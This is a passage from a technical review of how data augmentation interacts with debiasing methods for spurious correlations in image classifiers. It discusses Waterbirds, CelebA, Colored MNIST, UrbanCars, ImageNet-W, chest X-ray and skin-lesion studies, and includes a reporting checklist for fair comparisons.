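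D2CP beat the best earlier method in its category by 0.9 points on Waterbirds and 0.7 on CelebA. Changing the number of added inputs made a larger difference on Waterbirds, where D2CP scored 90.8% with the number used for the main results and between 84.5% and 87.9% with the four others that Zhao and colleagues tried. Their table of training settings lists the learning rate, weight decay and batch size but not augmentation, so readers can't tell from it whether D2CP's pipeline matched those behind the copied scores.

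The ablation is much better evidence that the method works. Standard training scored 75.0% on Waterbirds and 67.4% on CelebA, while the full method scored 90.8% and 91.8%. The gains of 16 and 24 points are both more than nine times their standard errors. If all the runs used the same pipeline, as is usual, augmentation alone can't explain the gains, although they might be smaller or larger with a different pipeline.

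Ye and colleagues are more explicit about augmentation, writing that they "don't apply any data augmentations during ERM training". However, their table also includes DFR scores of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, which match the published scores for DFR with base models trained on random crops and flips. If the scores were copied, the table compares a new method built on unaugmented training with an older one built on augmented training.

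The standard-training scores in that table, 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, have no standard deviations, whereas the new method's scores do. They may also come from another paper, in which case the statement about augmentation might not apply to them. This doesn't show that augmentation changed the ranking, but a reader would need to trace every score to its source to rule that out.

The papers also differ in how they describe their use of group labels. Zhao and colleagues classify D2CP as using no group labels, yet they report the version of each network with the highest worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels for the validation images. Ye and colleagues chose their own settings by worst-class accuracy, and they have separate columns for group labels in training and in validation, which makes it much easier to see which scores are comparable.

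Copied scores are still useful for checking a team's own implementation. If a rerun of JTT falls ten points short of the published result, the team should find out why before claiming to have beaten it. But the team should measure its new method's gain against baselines it ran itself, with the same pipeline.

### Reporting checklist

A paper that compares debiasing methods should report:

- every transform applied to training, validation and test images, with its strength and probability, and whether the pipeline preserves or removes the cue;
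- worst-group accuracy for each combination of method and pipeline, including standard training, and a list of any combinations not run;
- accuracy for every group, because the worst group may change from one pipeline to another;
- the method's gain with each pipeline and the interaction, with standard errors and the number of seeds;
- the number of test images in the smallest group;
- the network and its pretraining data, with the pretraining augmentation if known;
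- the number of settings tried for each combination, and the range of each setting;
- the rule for choosing settings and stopping training, and whether it used group labels or data from the test distribution;
- the origin of every baseline score, with the network, pipeline and selection rule behind any score copied from another paper.

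## Debiasing methods that contain an augmentation or depend on the cue

A crossed design requires changing the pipeline without changing the debiasing method, which isn't always possible. Some methods include an augmentation, so removing it changes the method. Others work only if a first model has learned the cue, so a pipeline that weakens the cue can disable them.

### A penalty on the difference between an image and its copy

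Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, propose a method called DAIR that trains on each image z together with an augmented copy z̃. Ordinary training on both would minimise the average of their losses. DAIR adds a penalty when the two losses differ:

½ℓ(z) + ½ℓ(z̃) + λ(√ℓ(z) − √ℓ(z̃))²

Here ℓ is the loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a network relies on colour and gives the correct label a probability of 82% when a digit is green but only 17% when the same digit is red. The two losses are about 0.2 and 1.8, which average 1.0, and the squared difference is about 0.8. With λ = 100 the penalty is 80, so the network can greatly reduce its total loss by ignoring colour.

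The square roots keep the penalty mild early in training, when both losses are large. A version that instead penalised the absolute difference sometimes collapsed to random guessing when λ was large.

Huang and colleagues tested DAIR on Colored MNIST with two kinds of copy. In one, the copies' colours matched the label 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the originals. In the other, each copy got a random mixture of red, green and blue. (These rates come from their appendix. The main text gives slightly different ones, but the reasoning below holds for both.) Test accuracies were:

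| Training | Copies with 90% matching colours | Copies with random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, originals only | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Standard training, originals and copies | 40.9% | 29.6% |
| DAIR, originals and copies | 72.6% | 73.1% |

Accuracy stayed below 50% when training on the copies without the penalty, and random colours lowered it by three points. Adding the penalty raised accuracy by 32 points with one kind of copy and 43 with the other.

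### Why the copies alone did not help

These results seem to conflict with those of Ilse and colleagues, whose standard training with hue changes and translation scored 74.1% without any penalty. The difference probably comes from the transforms and from how the original images were used.

The copies with 90% matching colours strengthen the cue. Across the originals and copies combined, colour predicts the label 85% of the time, the same as in ordinary Colored MNIST, so an optimal classifier still relies on colour.

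Random colours remove the cue only from the copies, and Huang and colleagues kept the originals in training with equal weight. A random mixture of three channels is almost never exactly the red or green of an original, so a classifier that is optimal on the training data can use colour on the pure red and green digits and shape on all the others. Every test image is pure red or green, so this classifier would score 10%. Occasional greyscale conversion fails for the same reason.

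The outcome would change if the copies' colours were drawn at random from red and green only. Colour would then match the label in 65% of all red and green training images (the average of 80% and 50%), less than the 75% for shape. An optimal classifier would use shape instead and score 75% at test. A narrower range of random colours would work better here because the copies with uninformative colours would be among the images that look like the test set.

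Ilse and colleagues appear to have replaced the originals with transformed images, because their network scored 72.1% in training, well below what it could have achieved by using colour on unaltered digits. If so, the two papers' results are compatible, and they show that random colours work when they replace the original colours but can fail when the originals remain.

Huang and colleagues did not report standard training on the randomly coloured copies alone. An optimal classifier trained that way would score 75%, slightly more than DAIR's 73.1%. DAIR beat their baseline by 43 points, but dropping the originals might have achieved the same gain without a penalty.

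#### When dropping the originals is not enough

Removing the originals helps less if the transform leaves part of the cue in the copies. Huang and colleagues show this with a linear regression in which the outcome is x plus noise. A spurious feature equals the outcome in training and is zero at test. The copies contain half of that feature's value plus a little noise.

The correct weight on x is 1. With their settings and unlimited data, standard training gives x a weight of 0 because the spurious feature predicts the outcome perfectly. Training on the originals and copies together gives a weight of 0.48, and training on the copies alone gives 0.62. DAIR's penalty brings the weight close to 1. Training without the penalty would also recover the correct weight if the noise in the copies were much stronger, so the penalty is most useful when the available transform is weak.

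Their experiment on ImageNet-9, a benchmark for reliance on backgrounds, suggests that the penalty can also help with photographs. The copies show each object on a background from a randomly chosen class. The last column below gives accuracy on test images whose backgrounds come from a different class chosen by a fixed rule.

| Training | Original test images | Objects on another class's background |
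|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 69.4% | 34.3% |
| Copies only | 49.4% | 50.5% |
| Originals and copies | 64.0% | 48.2% |
| Originals and copies, with DAIR | 72.9% | 62.0% |
| Originals and copies, with a penalty on differing predictions | 70.8% | 64.1% |

The penalties beat training on copies alone by at least 11 points on the mismatched backgrounds, but the copies-only model came from the benchmark's creators and may have been trained with different settings. Training on originals and copies together is a safer comparison, and the penalties beat it by 14 to 16 points. The last row uses an older type of penalty, which compares the network's predictions instead of its losses. It did about as well as DAIR, so most of the gain probably comes from requiring consistency in general.

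On Rotated MNIST, the penalty helped less when the transform was stronger, which in a crossed design is a negative interaction. When the copies had only small rotations and the test digits could have any angle, DAIR improved on augmentation alone. When the copies could also have any angle, neither DAIR nor any other penalty improved on augmentation alone.

### An extra loss based on the augmentation's random settings

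Akbar and colleagues separate these contributions more directly by comparing standard training, augmentation alone, and augmentation with an additional loss. They keep the augmented dataset the same size as the original, so extra training images can't explain an improvement.

Their extra loss is based on the instrumental variable from economics, a source of random variation in an input that affects the outcome only through that input. An augmentation's random settings, such as the size of a hue shift, play a similar role because they change the image but not its true label. If a model's errors tend to go in one direction when the hue moves towards green, the model must be responding to hue. The loss penalises this correlation between errors and settings. The full objective also includes the ordinary prediction loss, because several different models could have errors uncorrelated with the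 settings.

Akbar and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, training with the extra loss is equivalent to training against the worst augmentation within a certain range. If the augmentation changes spurious features, the resulting model is less biased than one trained with augmentation alone.

The experimental evidence for the extra loss is weaker. On Colored MNIST, they applied small changes to hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position. Augmentation alone improved substantially on standard training, and the best version of the extra loss did best overall. A hue change clearly manipulates colour directly, although they write that these transforms don't. Part of the improvement may therefore come from making the cue harder to learn, as in the cat-and-dog experiment, even if small hue changes don't hide the original colour.

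They also used 12 datasets from an optical device. A light sensor in the device measures the brightness of tiny images on a screen, while hidden lights disturb both the images and the measurements. The error measure runs from 0 for the true relationship to 1 for a completely confounded one. The results below use the best of three ways to choose the strength of the extra loss.

| Augmentation | Standard training | Augmentation alone | With the extra loss |
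|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and flips | 0.827 | 0.617 | 0.619 |
| Random rearrangement of pixels | 0.827 | 0.513 | 0.527 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.827 | 0.707 | 0.639 |
| All of them | 0.823 | 0.513 | 0.509 |

Most of the improvement over standard training came from the augmentation, which alone lowered the error by 0.12 to 0.31. Adding the extra loss lowered it by a further 0.07 with Gaussian noise and made almost no difference otherwise. Akbar and colleagues found no significant difference between using the extra loss and using augmentation alone, but they conclude that the extra loss dominates, noting that augmentation alone was never significantly better.

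### Corrupting the core feature on purpose

A debiasing method can also use augmentation to corrupt the core feature so that only the cue remains, as *Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) does. For example, shuffling the patches of a photograph destroys the outline of a bird but leaves much of the water recognisable. If a classifier trained on the shuffled images still predicts the label better than chance, it must be using the background.

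The method uses this biased classifier only to identify the images in which the cue is misleading, then gives them more weight when training the final model on intact images. One version weights each image by p(y)/p(y | T(x)), where y is the label and T(x) is the corrupted image. Suppose the two labels are equally common and the corrupted background points to the correct one 95% of the time. An image that fits this pattern gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and an image that contradicts it gets 0.5/0.05, or 10. The two groups then count equally in total, so the background no longer predicts the label.

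Testing the transform alone would be uninformative, since nobody expects a classifier trained only on shuffled birds to recognise intact ones. A better check is to use a different corruption. Puli and colleagues use random crops and Gaussian noise as controls, which change the image considerably but are not designed to destroy the core feature. If they worked as well as shuffling, the benefit would have to come from something other than destroying that feature, such as handicapping the first model by any means.

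### The runs that such a method needs

For a method that combines a transform with a new training objective, a team needs four runs in addition to standard training on the original images:

- Standard training with the transform. If the method keeps the originals, the team should run this both with the originals and without them.
- The new objective without the transform, if that is possible. DAIR has no such version. If the copy is identical to the original, the penalty is always zero and the method reduces to standard training.
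- The transform and the objective together.
- The objective with a control transform, which changes the image about as much but leaves the cue alone. For DAIR on Colored MNIST, this could be a shift of a few pixels.

A control augmentation that leaves the cue unchanged matters most when a method's objective can't be used without augmentation, as with DAIR. If DAIR gained as much from shifted digits as from recoloured ones, its penalty would be acting as a general regulariser. If it gained nothing from shifted digits, its benefit would depend on a transform that changes the cue, and so on someone knowing what the cue is.

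#### A generative method for Waterbirds

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) is an example of how much can remain unknown when some of these runs are missing. Its method cuts the bird out of each Waterbirds training image and uses an image generator to place it in four new scenes: an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest. A contrastive stage then trains the network to produce similar features for the same bird in different scenes. The last stage fine-tunes the network with Group DRO, after two epochs in which all groups have equal weight.

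The table lists their worst-group accuracies and the runs that would separate the parts.

| Run | Images | Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Original | Standard | 70.8% |
| Transform alone | With generated scenes | Standard | Not reported |
| Group DRO alone | Original | Group DRO | 91.6% |
| Transform and Group DRO | With generated scenes | Group DRO | 89.6% |
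| Full method | With generated scenes | Contrastive stage, then Group DRO | 92.5% |
| Control transform | New scenes of the same type as the original background | Contrastive stage, then Group DRO | Not reported |

The most important missing experiment is standard training on the generated images. Each bird appears in two generated water scenes and two generated land scenes, so the background in these images doesn't predict the label. Even if the original images are included, the background matches the kind of bird in only about 59% of the combined set, compared with 95% of the originals. Without this experiment, Yadav and colleagues can't rule out that standard training on the generated images would close most of the 22-point gap.

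The Group DRO score suggests the opposite. Without generated images, Group DRO scores less than one point below the full method, and the standard deviation of its score is 1.3 points. It also scores two points higher than Group DRO with the generated images. If the 91.6% comes from a different training setup, the comparison is not matched, but as it stands it gives no evidence that the generated images help by themselves.

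The contrastive stage adds 2.9 points to the rest of the method. Yadav and colleagues take this as confirmation that generated data are not enough unless the network is also made to ignore the changing backgrounds. But removing the stage also removes ten epochs of training, which could matter regardless of the backgrounds. The control transform would test this. It would use the same cut-outs and image generator, but place each bird in new scenes of its original type, water or land. The network would still train on new images for the extra ten epochs, while the cue would stay as predictive as before.

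The fine-tuning recipe also has a large effect. Without the two equal-weight epochs, worst-group accuracy fell to 87.7%, and without separate learning rates for different layers it fell to 85.8%. Both drops are larger than the contrastive stage's contribution, so a fair Group DRO baseline would need the same recipe.

### Methods that learn from a first model's mistakes

JTT's second model trains on extra copies of the images that its first model misclassified. Puli and colleagues point out that this relies on an assumption: the first model's mistakes must come from its use of the cue. An augmentation that weakens the cue can break this assumption in four steps:

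1. The first model relies less on the cue, so it classifies more of the images that contradict the cue correctly.
2. Fewer of those images enter the set of mistakes. Blurred, unusual and mislabelled images take their place.
3. The second training set therefore repeats difficult images in general, and the cue remains almost as predictive as before.
4. The second model has little new reason to ignore the cue, and may fit the difficult images at the expense of ordinary ones.

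The following numbers are invented. A training set contains 9,500 images in which the cue matches the label and 500 in which it doesn't. Each misclassified image appears 20 times in the second training set, and every other image appears once.

| | First model relies heavily on the cue | First model relies on it less |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes where the cue matches the label | 190 | 475 |
| Mistakes where the cue contradicts the label | 400 | 75 |
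| Share of all mistakes that contradict the cue | 68% | 14% |
| Share of the second training set that contradicts the cue | 38% | 9% |

With a strongly biased first model, JTT raises the share of contradicting images from 5% to 38%. With the less biased model, it raises the share only to 9%, and almost half of the second training set consists of repeated images that are difficult for reasons unrelated to the cue.

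Label noise makes this worse. Suppose a team runs JTT on greyscale Colored MNIST and the first model classifies every digit's shape correctly. Its only mistakes are the 25% of images with flipped labels. Repeating those images 20 times would make the wrong label more than six times as common as the right one for every shape, so the second model would learn the rule backwards and have a test accuracy of 25%. Any repetition factor above three would reverse the rule. Tuning on validation data would probably select a smaller factor, but then JTT would have no advantage over standard training.

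Group DRO doesn't have this weakness, because it takes its groups from labels instead of inferring them from a model's mistakes. D2CP, by Zhao and colleagues, forms its groups by predicting the cue in each image, so it could fail if augmentation hid the cue from its predictor.

#### Indirect evidence from SpuCoMNIST

Joshi and colleagues' SpuCo package includes SpuCoMNIST, a digit benchmark in which researchers can control how much the cue varies between images. With a highly variable cue, standard training scored 86.4%, Group DRO 92.3% and JTT 32.5% (with a standard deviation of 43.7 points).

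A standard deviation that large means the runs had very different outcomes. For example, three runs with scores of about 7%, 7% and 83% would give the reported figures. JTT therefore seems to have worked reasonably well in at least one run and failed badly in others.

One would expect this collapse if JTT's first model made too few useful mistakes. Standard training already scored 86.4%, so it can't have depended much on the cue, and Group DRO still improved on it by about six points. But Joshi and colleagues changed the cue's variability, not the augmentation, and poor tuning or unstable training could also explain the failed runs. The result justifies testing how JTT responds to augmentation, but it doesn't show that augmentation causes the same collapse.

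Puli and colleagues report that JTT does better when its first model trains on images with a corrupted core feature, which should make that model depend more on the cue. Weakening that dependence may well harm JTT, though this evidence is indirect.

No published study appears to have tested this directly. A suitable experiment would run JTT with several strengths of one cue-weakening transform, such as hue jitter, and retune the repetition factor each time. It should report worst-group accuracy, the share of the first model's mistakes that contradict the cue, and the share of all cue-contradicting images that the first model misclassifies. If both shares fell before JTT's gain disappeared, that would support the explanation above. If they stayed high, the problem would have to be in the second stage.

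#### Separate pipelines for the two stages

The two stages benefit from different augmentation, so there is little reason to give them the same pipeline. The cue should be easy for the first model to learn, which is a reason to use no augmentation, transforms that leave the cue alone, or a corruption of the core feature like the one Puli and colleagues use. The second model makes the final predictions, so it can use whatever pipeline gives the best results.

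The team should collect the first model's mistakes on unaltered images, or on images with the same fixed corruption used in its training. If the images are randomly cropped, the model could misclassify one only because the crop missed the object. Strong colour distortion during pretraining could also leave the first model with too few colour-related mistakes.

When a debiasing method uses a different augmentation pipeline in each stage, the first-stage pipeline is part of the method, so the matched baseline is standard training with the second-stage pipeline. The team should also run the method with the second-stage pipeline in both stages to measure how much of the gain comes from using different pipelines.

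## Testing whether a model ignores the cue or has moved to another

Worst-group accuracy covers only the cues a benchmark uses to define its groups. A model that scores well on all four Waterbirds groups probably doesn't depend much on the background, but it might still depend on something nobody labelled, such as how large the bird appears in the frame. If that cue also predicts the label in the test set, the score will stay high. A pipeline or debiasing method that blocks one cue can make a model rely more on another, because the other cue still helps lower the training loss.

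### Two cues in the same images

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built the UrbanCars dataset to measure this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each image shows a car pasted onto a scene, with another object to its right. The label is whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup truck. The two cues are the background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow).

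Each cue matches the label in 95% of the 8,000 training images, independently of the other. Both cues match in 90.25% of the images, only the object matches in 4.75%, only the background matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or 20 images. In the test set, all eight combinations of car, background and object are equally common.

Li and colleagues first average the groups' test accuracies, weighting each group by its share of the training data. They then subtract this average from the accuracy on three kinds of image:

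- The background gap uses images in which only the background misleads.
- The object gap uses images in which only the object misleads.
- The combined gap uses images in which both mislead.

A large negative gap means accuracy falls sharply when the cue is wrong. Worst-group accuracy is not the main measure because it mostly reflects the images in which both cues are wrong, so it can't show which cue a model relies on.

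| Training | Weighted average accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| AugMix | 98.2% | −10.3 | −12.1 | −70.2 |
| JTT, first model trained for one epoch | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, first model trained for two epochs | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| Group DRO, both cues labelled | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
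| Group DRO, only the background labelled | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, only the object labelled | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |

CutMix more than halved the object gap but nearly tripled the background gap. This fits Boland and colleagues' results, in which CutMix suppressed small squares but not noise across the whole image. Testing only for reliance on the object would have made CutMix look successful.

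JTT's result depended on when its first model stopped training. After one epoch of standard training, the network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. A first model stopped after one epoch therefore misclassifies mainly images with misleading backgrounds, and repeating those images in training shrinks the background gap. Stopping after two epochs shrank the object gap and enlarged the background gap. Li and colleagues conclude that a network learns different cues at different times, so the mistakes it makes at one point in training can't identify them all.

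Group DRO reduced both gaps when it had labels for both cues. With labels for only one, it increased reliance on the other. Suppose a benchmark had recorded only the background, and the object still matched the label in 95% of test images. Based on the measured accuracies, Group DRO would have raised accuracy on images with a misleading background from about 81% to 89%. But on images in which only the object misled, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 69.1%. The combined gap shrank from 68.5 to 56.5 points, so the model did better on the hardest images even though it relied more on the object. (The baseline here is standard training tuned with the same background labels.)

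Some of the smaller increases are not convincing. The test set has 500 images, and the accuracy behind each gap depends on only about 125 of them, so one image changes it by 0.8 points. The scores are averages over six runs, but every run uses the same images. AugMix's object gap is only 0.9 points larger than standard training's, which is weak evidence of greater reliance on the object. The changes of about 16 to 30 points for CutMix and for Group DRO with one labelled cue are far too large to dismiss for this reason.

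### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a cue that nobody had planted. Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, but none of its validation photographs of cartons do. They created a test set called ImageNet-W by adding a similar watermark to every validation image. A standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. If the watermark had only made the images harder to read, accuracy on cartons would have fallen too.

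They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with augmentations aimed at the watermark, texture or background. The texture gap in the table is the drop in accuracy on images repainted in other styles. The background gap is the drop in accuracy when an object's background changes from one typical of its class to a random one.

| Last-layer training | Accuracy change with watermark | Carton accuracy change with watermark | Texture gap | Background gap |
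|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
| Texture augmentation | −25.9 | +36 | −64.0 | −5.7 |
| Background augmentation | −25.0 | +36 | −68.4 | −4.7 |
| Watermark augmentation | −5.8 | +14 | −69.3 | −5.3 |
| All three, one last layer | −6.7 | +18 | −66.8 | −5.1 |
| All three, Last Layer Ensemble | −6.2 | +10 | −61.0 | −3.8 |

Each targeted augmentation reduced reliance on its own cue. Li and colleagues also report that texture and background augmentation increased reliance on the watermark, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the UrbanCars results. ImageNet has 50 validation images of cartons, so the increase from 30 to 36 points amounts to only three images. The overall fall in accuracy barely changed.

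#### The proposed remedy

The proposed remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each augmentation and another for the original images, all on the same features. An additional classifier predicts which kind of altered image the input most resembles, and the model gives more weight to the matching layer. This avoids forcing one layer to fit augmentations that may conflict.

On UrbanCars, the ensemble method reduced the background, object and combined gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with a weighted average accuracy of 96.7%. However, its augmentations use outlines of the cars and objects to swap backgrounds and objects between the two classes. JTT had no such information. The main UrbanCars comparison doesn't include standard training on the same swapped images, so we can't tell from it how much the ensemble added.

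The ImageNet results allow that comparison. Training one layer with all three augmentations reduced the watermark's effect from 25.4 to 6.7 points, and the ensemble reduced it only slightly further, to 6.2. Augmentation therefore accounted for almost all of the reduction. For texture and background, the ensemble contributed more than the augmentations did.

### Four tests for a trained model

Decodability before training shows which cues a pipeline leaves in the images. To find out which of them the trained model uses, a team can run four tests, beginning with the one that needs no edited images:

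1. Measure accuracy by group for every annotated cue, including combinations of cues where there are enough images.
2. Make pairs of images in which only the targeted cue differs, and count how often the predicted label changes.
3. Repeat the paired test with a cue that the pipeline doesn't alter.
4. Repeat it with a control edit that changes the image about as much but leaves the cues and the core feature alone.

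Group accuracy shows where a model fails, but *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that low accuracy on a subgroup may not reveal whether one cue, several cues or missing evidence for the task caused the errors. Group results can still help a team decide which edits are worth making. Ravuru and Srivastava, for example, first take examples that contain a suspicious pattern but have a different label from the one it usually predicts. If the model predicts the associated label significantly more often on these examples than it does when the pattern is absent, they then make edited examples.

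The *flip rate* is the share of pairs of original and edited images in which the prediction changes. On UrbanCars, the targeted edit could replace an alley behind a sedan with a forest road while keeping the sedan and the fire hydrant. If the prediction changes from urban to country, the model responded to the background. The team should also report the change in predicted probability, because a model can respond strongly to an edit without crossing the decision threshold. A low flip rate is not enough on its own, since a model that gives every image the same label has a flip rate of zero.

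If the pipeline randomises backgrounds, the edit for the untouched cue would replace the fire hydrant with a cow. To show that reliance has moved, the team also has to test the same pairs on a model given standard training without the pipeline. If the flip rate for objects is 10% without background randomisation and 25% with it, reliance on the object has probably grown. If the rate is 25% in both cases, the reliance on the object was already there without randomisation.

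*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that a model invariant to a complete set of edits in paired tests depends only on the core feature, but in practice any set covers only some of the cues in real data. Low flip rates for the background and the object therefore don't show whether the model relies on another cue, such as the angle of the car.

The control edit estimates how sensitive the model is to image changes in general. Unlike the control transforms in the previous section, which were part of training, this edit is applied only to test images. If changing the background flips 12% of predictions and a control edit of similar size flips 11%, the test provides little evidence that the model relies on the background. For edits made by an image generator, a good control is to have the generator reproduce the image without changing the cue, since the generator may leave its own traces in the image.

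### A worked case from chest X-rays

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) carried out most of these steps in a preprint, *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*. Their classifier detects pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The cue is the view, meaning whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. They built ten training sets in which the view predicted effusion increasingly well. In the most biased set, 81.0% of back-to-front images showed effusion, compared with 0.6% of front-to-back ones.

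They then used their image generator, RadCF, to change the view of each test image while trying to keep everything else about the patient the same. The flip rate rose from 11% with the least biased training set to 47% with the most biased. As a control, they mirrored the original images, moved them slightly or altered their colours. The flip rate for these edits stayed about the same at every level of bias, so a general rise in sensitivity to image changes can't explain the increase.

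Xing and colleagues measured performance on the real images by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a healthy one. AUC stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten models, and the team concludes that standard accuracy measures miss the reliance on view. But AUC did decline as the bias grew. The test images evidently didn't share the strongest training bias, because if they had, the view alone would have given an AUC of about 0.96. The decline was therefore a less specific warning, since it didn't show that the view was the cause.

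#### Comparing ways to reduce the reliance

In a separate experiment, they compared three ways of extending the biased training data. One duplicated images with rare combinations of view and diagnosis, another used ordinary augmentation (crops, rotations, colour jitter and erasing), and the third added generated copies with the view changed. All three doubled the number of images, so differences between them can't come from the amount of training data.

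| Training data | Flip rate, lowest bias | Flip rate, middle bias | Flip rate, highest bias | AUC on real images, highest bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased set only | 7.0% | 25.3% | 59.3% | 0.703 |
| Duplicated rare combinations | 21.4% | 30.7% | 46.8% | 0.734 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 8.8% | 26.3% | 65.5% | 0.714 |
| View-changed copies | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.5% | 0.712 |

At the highest bias, view-changed copies reduced the flip rate to 11.5%, while ordinary augmentation left it at 65.5%. The higher rate is expected, because a rotated or cropped X-ray usually still shows its original view and so preserves the cue. AUC on the real images hardly differed between the two, so comparing AUC alone would have missed the change in reliance on the cue.

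Duplicating rare combinations tripled the flip rate at the lowest bias, but the model may not have relied more on the view. Only 13% of the images in that set show effusion, so an ordinary model probably assigns most images a probability well below the 50% threshold. Duplication could raise those probabilities and bring more predictions close enough to the threshold for a small change to flip them. This is another reason to report changes in probability as well as flips.

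A classifier trained on generated copies could learn to ignore that generator's way of changing the view and still respond to real differences. Xing and colleagues therefore used one version of RadCF to make the training copies and another to make the test pairs. This is a sensible precaution, but both versions belong to the same family and may make similar mistakes. The paper is also inconsistent about which version made the training copies. In the main text it is the version used for the test pairs, while in the appendix it is the other one, with an explanation of why the two differ.

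The edits are another source of uncertainty. In the paper's main test of RadCF, changing the view succeeded 99.6% of the time, but a separate classifier found the intended effusion status in only 72.6% of the edited images. That classifier makes mistakes, so the generator did not necessarily alter the disease in all the others. Still, some flips may be correct because the edited image no longer shows the same condition. Unless this problem grows with the training bias, it can't explain why the flip rate rose, but it makes the absolute rates hard to interpret. The control edits don't resolve this uncertainty because they didn't use the generator.

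The study also doesn't test whether the improved model moved to another cue. RadCF can change a patient's apparent age and sex as well as the view, so the same method could measure the flip rate for those attributes before and after adding view-changed copies.

### When the augmentation introduces a cue

An edit that removes one cue can add another. In *CAMEO*, also a preprint, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish melanoma from other skin lesions without relying on the surrounding skin. Their method estimates the lesion's outline from the parts of the image that most affect an existing classifier's prediction, then repaints the skin around the lesion. An early version used one flat colour, and later versions used textured skin tones.

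They tested the models on 342 images, half of them melanomas, and again after repainting the skin in every image.

| Skin in the added training images | Original test images | Repainted test images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repainting, average of five runs | 82.7% | 74.5% | −8.2 |
| Flat colour | 78.7% | 56.4% | −22.3 |
| Textured skin tones, earlier version | 82.7% | 81.0% | −1.7 |
| Textured skin tones, final version, average of five runs | 83.6% | 81.5% | −2.1 |
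| Random backgrounds that don't resemble skin | 83.0% | 81.6% | −1.4 |

The flat-colour model lost far more accuracy on repainted images than models trained without repainting. Attia and Mukherjee conclude that an unrealistic background gives the model a new shortcut. But random backgrounds are also unrealistic, and they worked as well as textured skin. The flat colour, or something else about that early version, is therefore a more likely cause than a lack of realism.

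The early version may have repainted melanomas more often than other lesions, since Attia and Mukherjee list equal treatment of the two classes among the changes in the final version. If a flat background appeared mostly with melanomas in training, it would predict melanoma, and a model that relied on it might give nearly every repainted test image the same diagnosis. Its accuracy would then be close to 50%, not far from the measured 56.4%. But the earlier textured version did much better, so unequal repainting would not be enough to explain the result unless flat colour is also easier to detect than texture. The flat-colour model may instead have performed poorly because its training images lacked the texture of the repainted test images.

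Two checks would help separate these explanations. The team could count how many repainted images the model calls melanoma. If the repainting has not become a cue, this should be about half. The team could also repaint each background in its own average colour. The skin tone would then stay the same, so any flips would have to come from the repainting.

For their paired test, they placed each of 150 lesions on six skin tones. The final version changed its diagnosis in 5.4% of cases, compared with 19.8% for the model trained without repainting. However, the same repainting procedure produced both the training images and the test pairs, the circularity that Xing and colleagues tried to avoid. The random-background model is reassuring here because it did well on repainted skin without having trained on it.

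The estimated outlines were also inaccurate. Their average overlap with dermatologists' outlines was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some edits probably changed part of the lesion or left some of the original skin in place. Every model was tested on the same images, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't guarantee that only the background changed.

The benefit was small on real photographs. On 100 images of darker skin from another source, the final model classified 66 correctly and the model trained without repainting classified 64. After Attia and Mukherjee excluded the 37 images least like the training data, the final model classified one fewer correctly than the other model. The sample is too small to rule out a useful gain, but the lower flip rate on repainted images is not yet evidence of better diagnosis on darker skin.

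## What to conclude when augmentation alone closes the gap

If a matched comparison shows that standard training with augmentation does as well on the worst group as the debiasing method, the team could conclude that augmentation is a legitimate remedy and that the method failed to beat it. A critic could reply that whoever chose the transform already knew the spurious cue, so the result should be ranked with those of other methods that are given such knowledge. Someone else might conclude that, with this pipeline, the benchmark no longer measures debiasing. The same scores can fit all three readings, so choosing between them requires information about the transform.

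### Augmentation as a remedy

For a hospital that needs a reliable tumour detector, it doesn't matter whether a new loss function or a colour transform makes the detector reliable. If the transform works as well as the debiasing method and costs less, the hospital has no reason to use the debiasing method.

*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence for this position. It studies models that must work in new domains, such as hospitals that supplied no training data. Some features that vary between domains help predict the label everywhere, while others correlate with it only in the training set. A *targeted augmentation* randomises the misleading features and leaves the useful ones unchanged. Generic augmentation, such as mirroring, changes neither kind, and domain-invariant augmentation randomises both.

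Their theory covers a linear model with D training domains and p features that vary between domains, only a few of them useful. In a small sample of domains, useful and misleading features are correlated by chance, and more images from the same domains don't help. Write C for the extra error, compared with the best possible model, of a model that ignores all p features. Gao and colleagues prove the following about the expected extra error:

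- Without augmentation, or with generic augmentation, it is at least C(1 − D/p) when D is smaller than p.
- With domain-invariant augmentation, it is exactly C, however many domains there are.
- With targeted augmentation, it shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D, once there are enough domains for the number of useful features.

The simulations use 5 useful features and 500 misleading ones. With those settings and 200 training domains, the bounds imply that the extra error is at least 60% of C without augmentation and at most about 6% of C with targeted augmentation.

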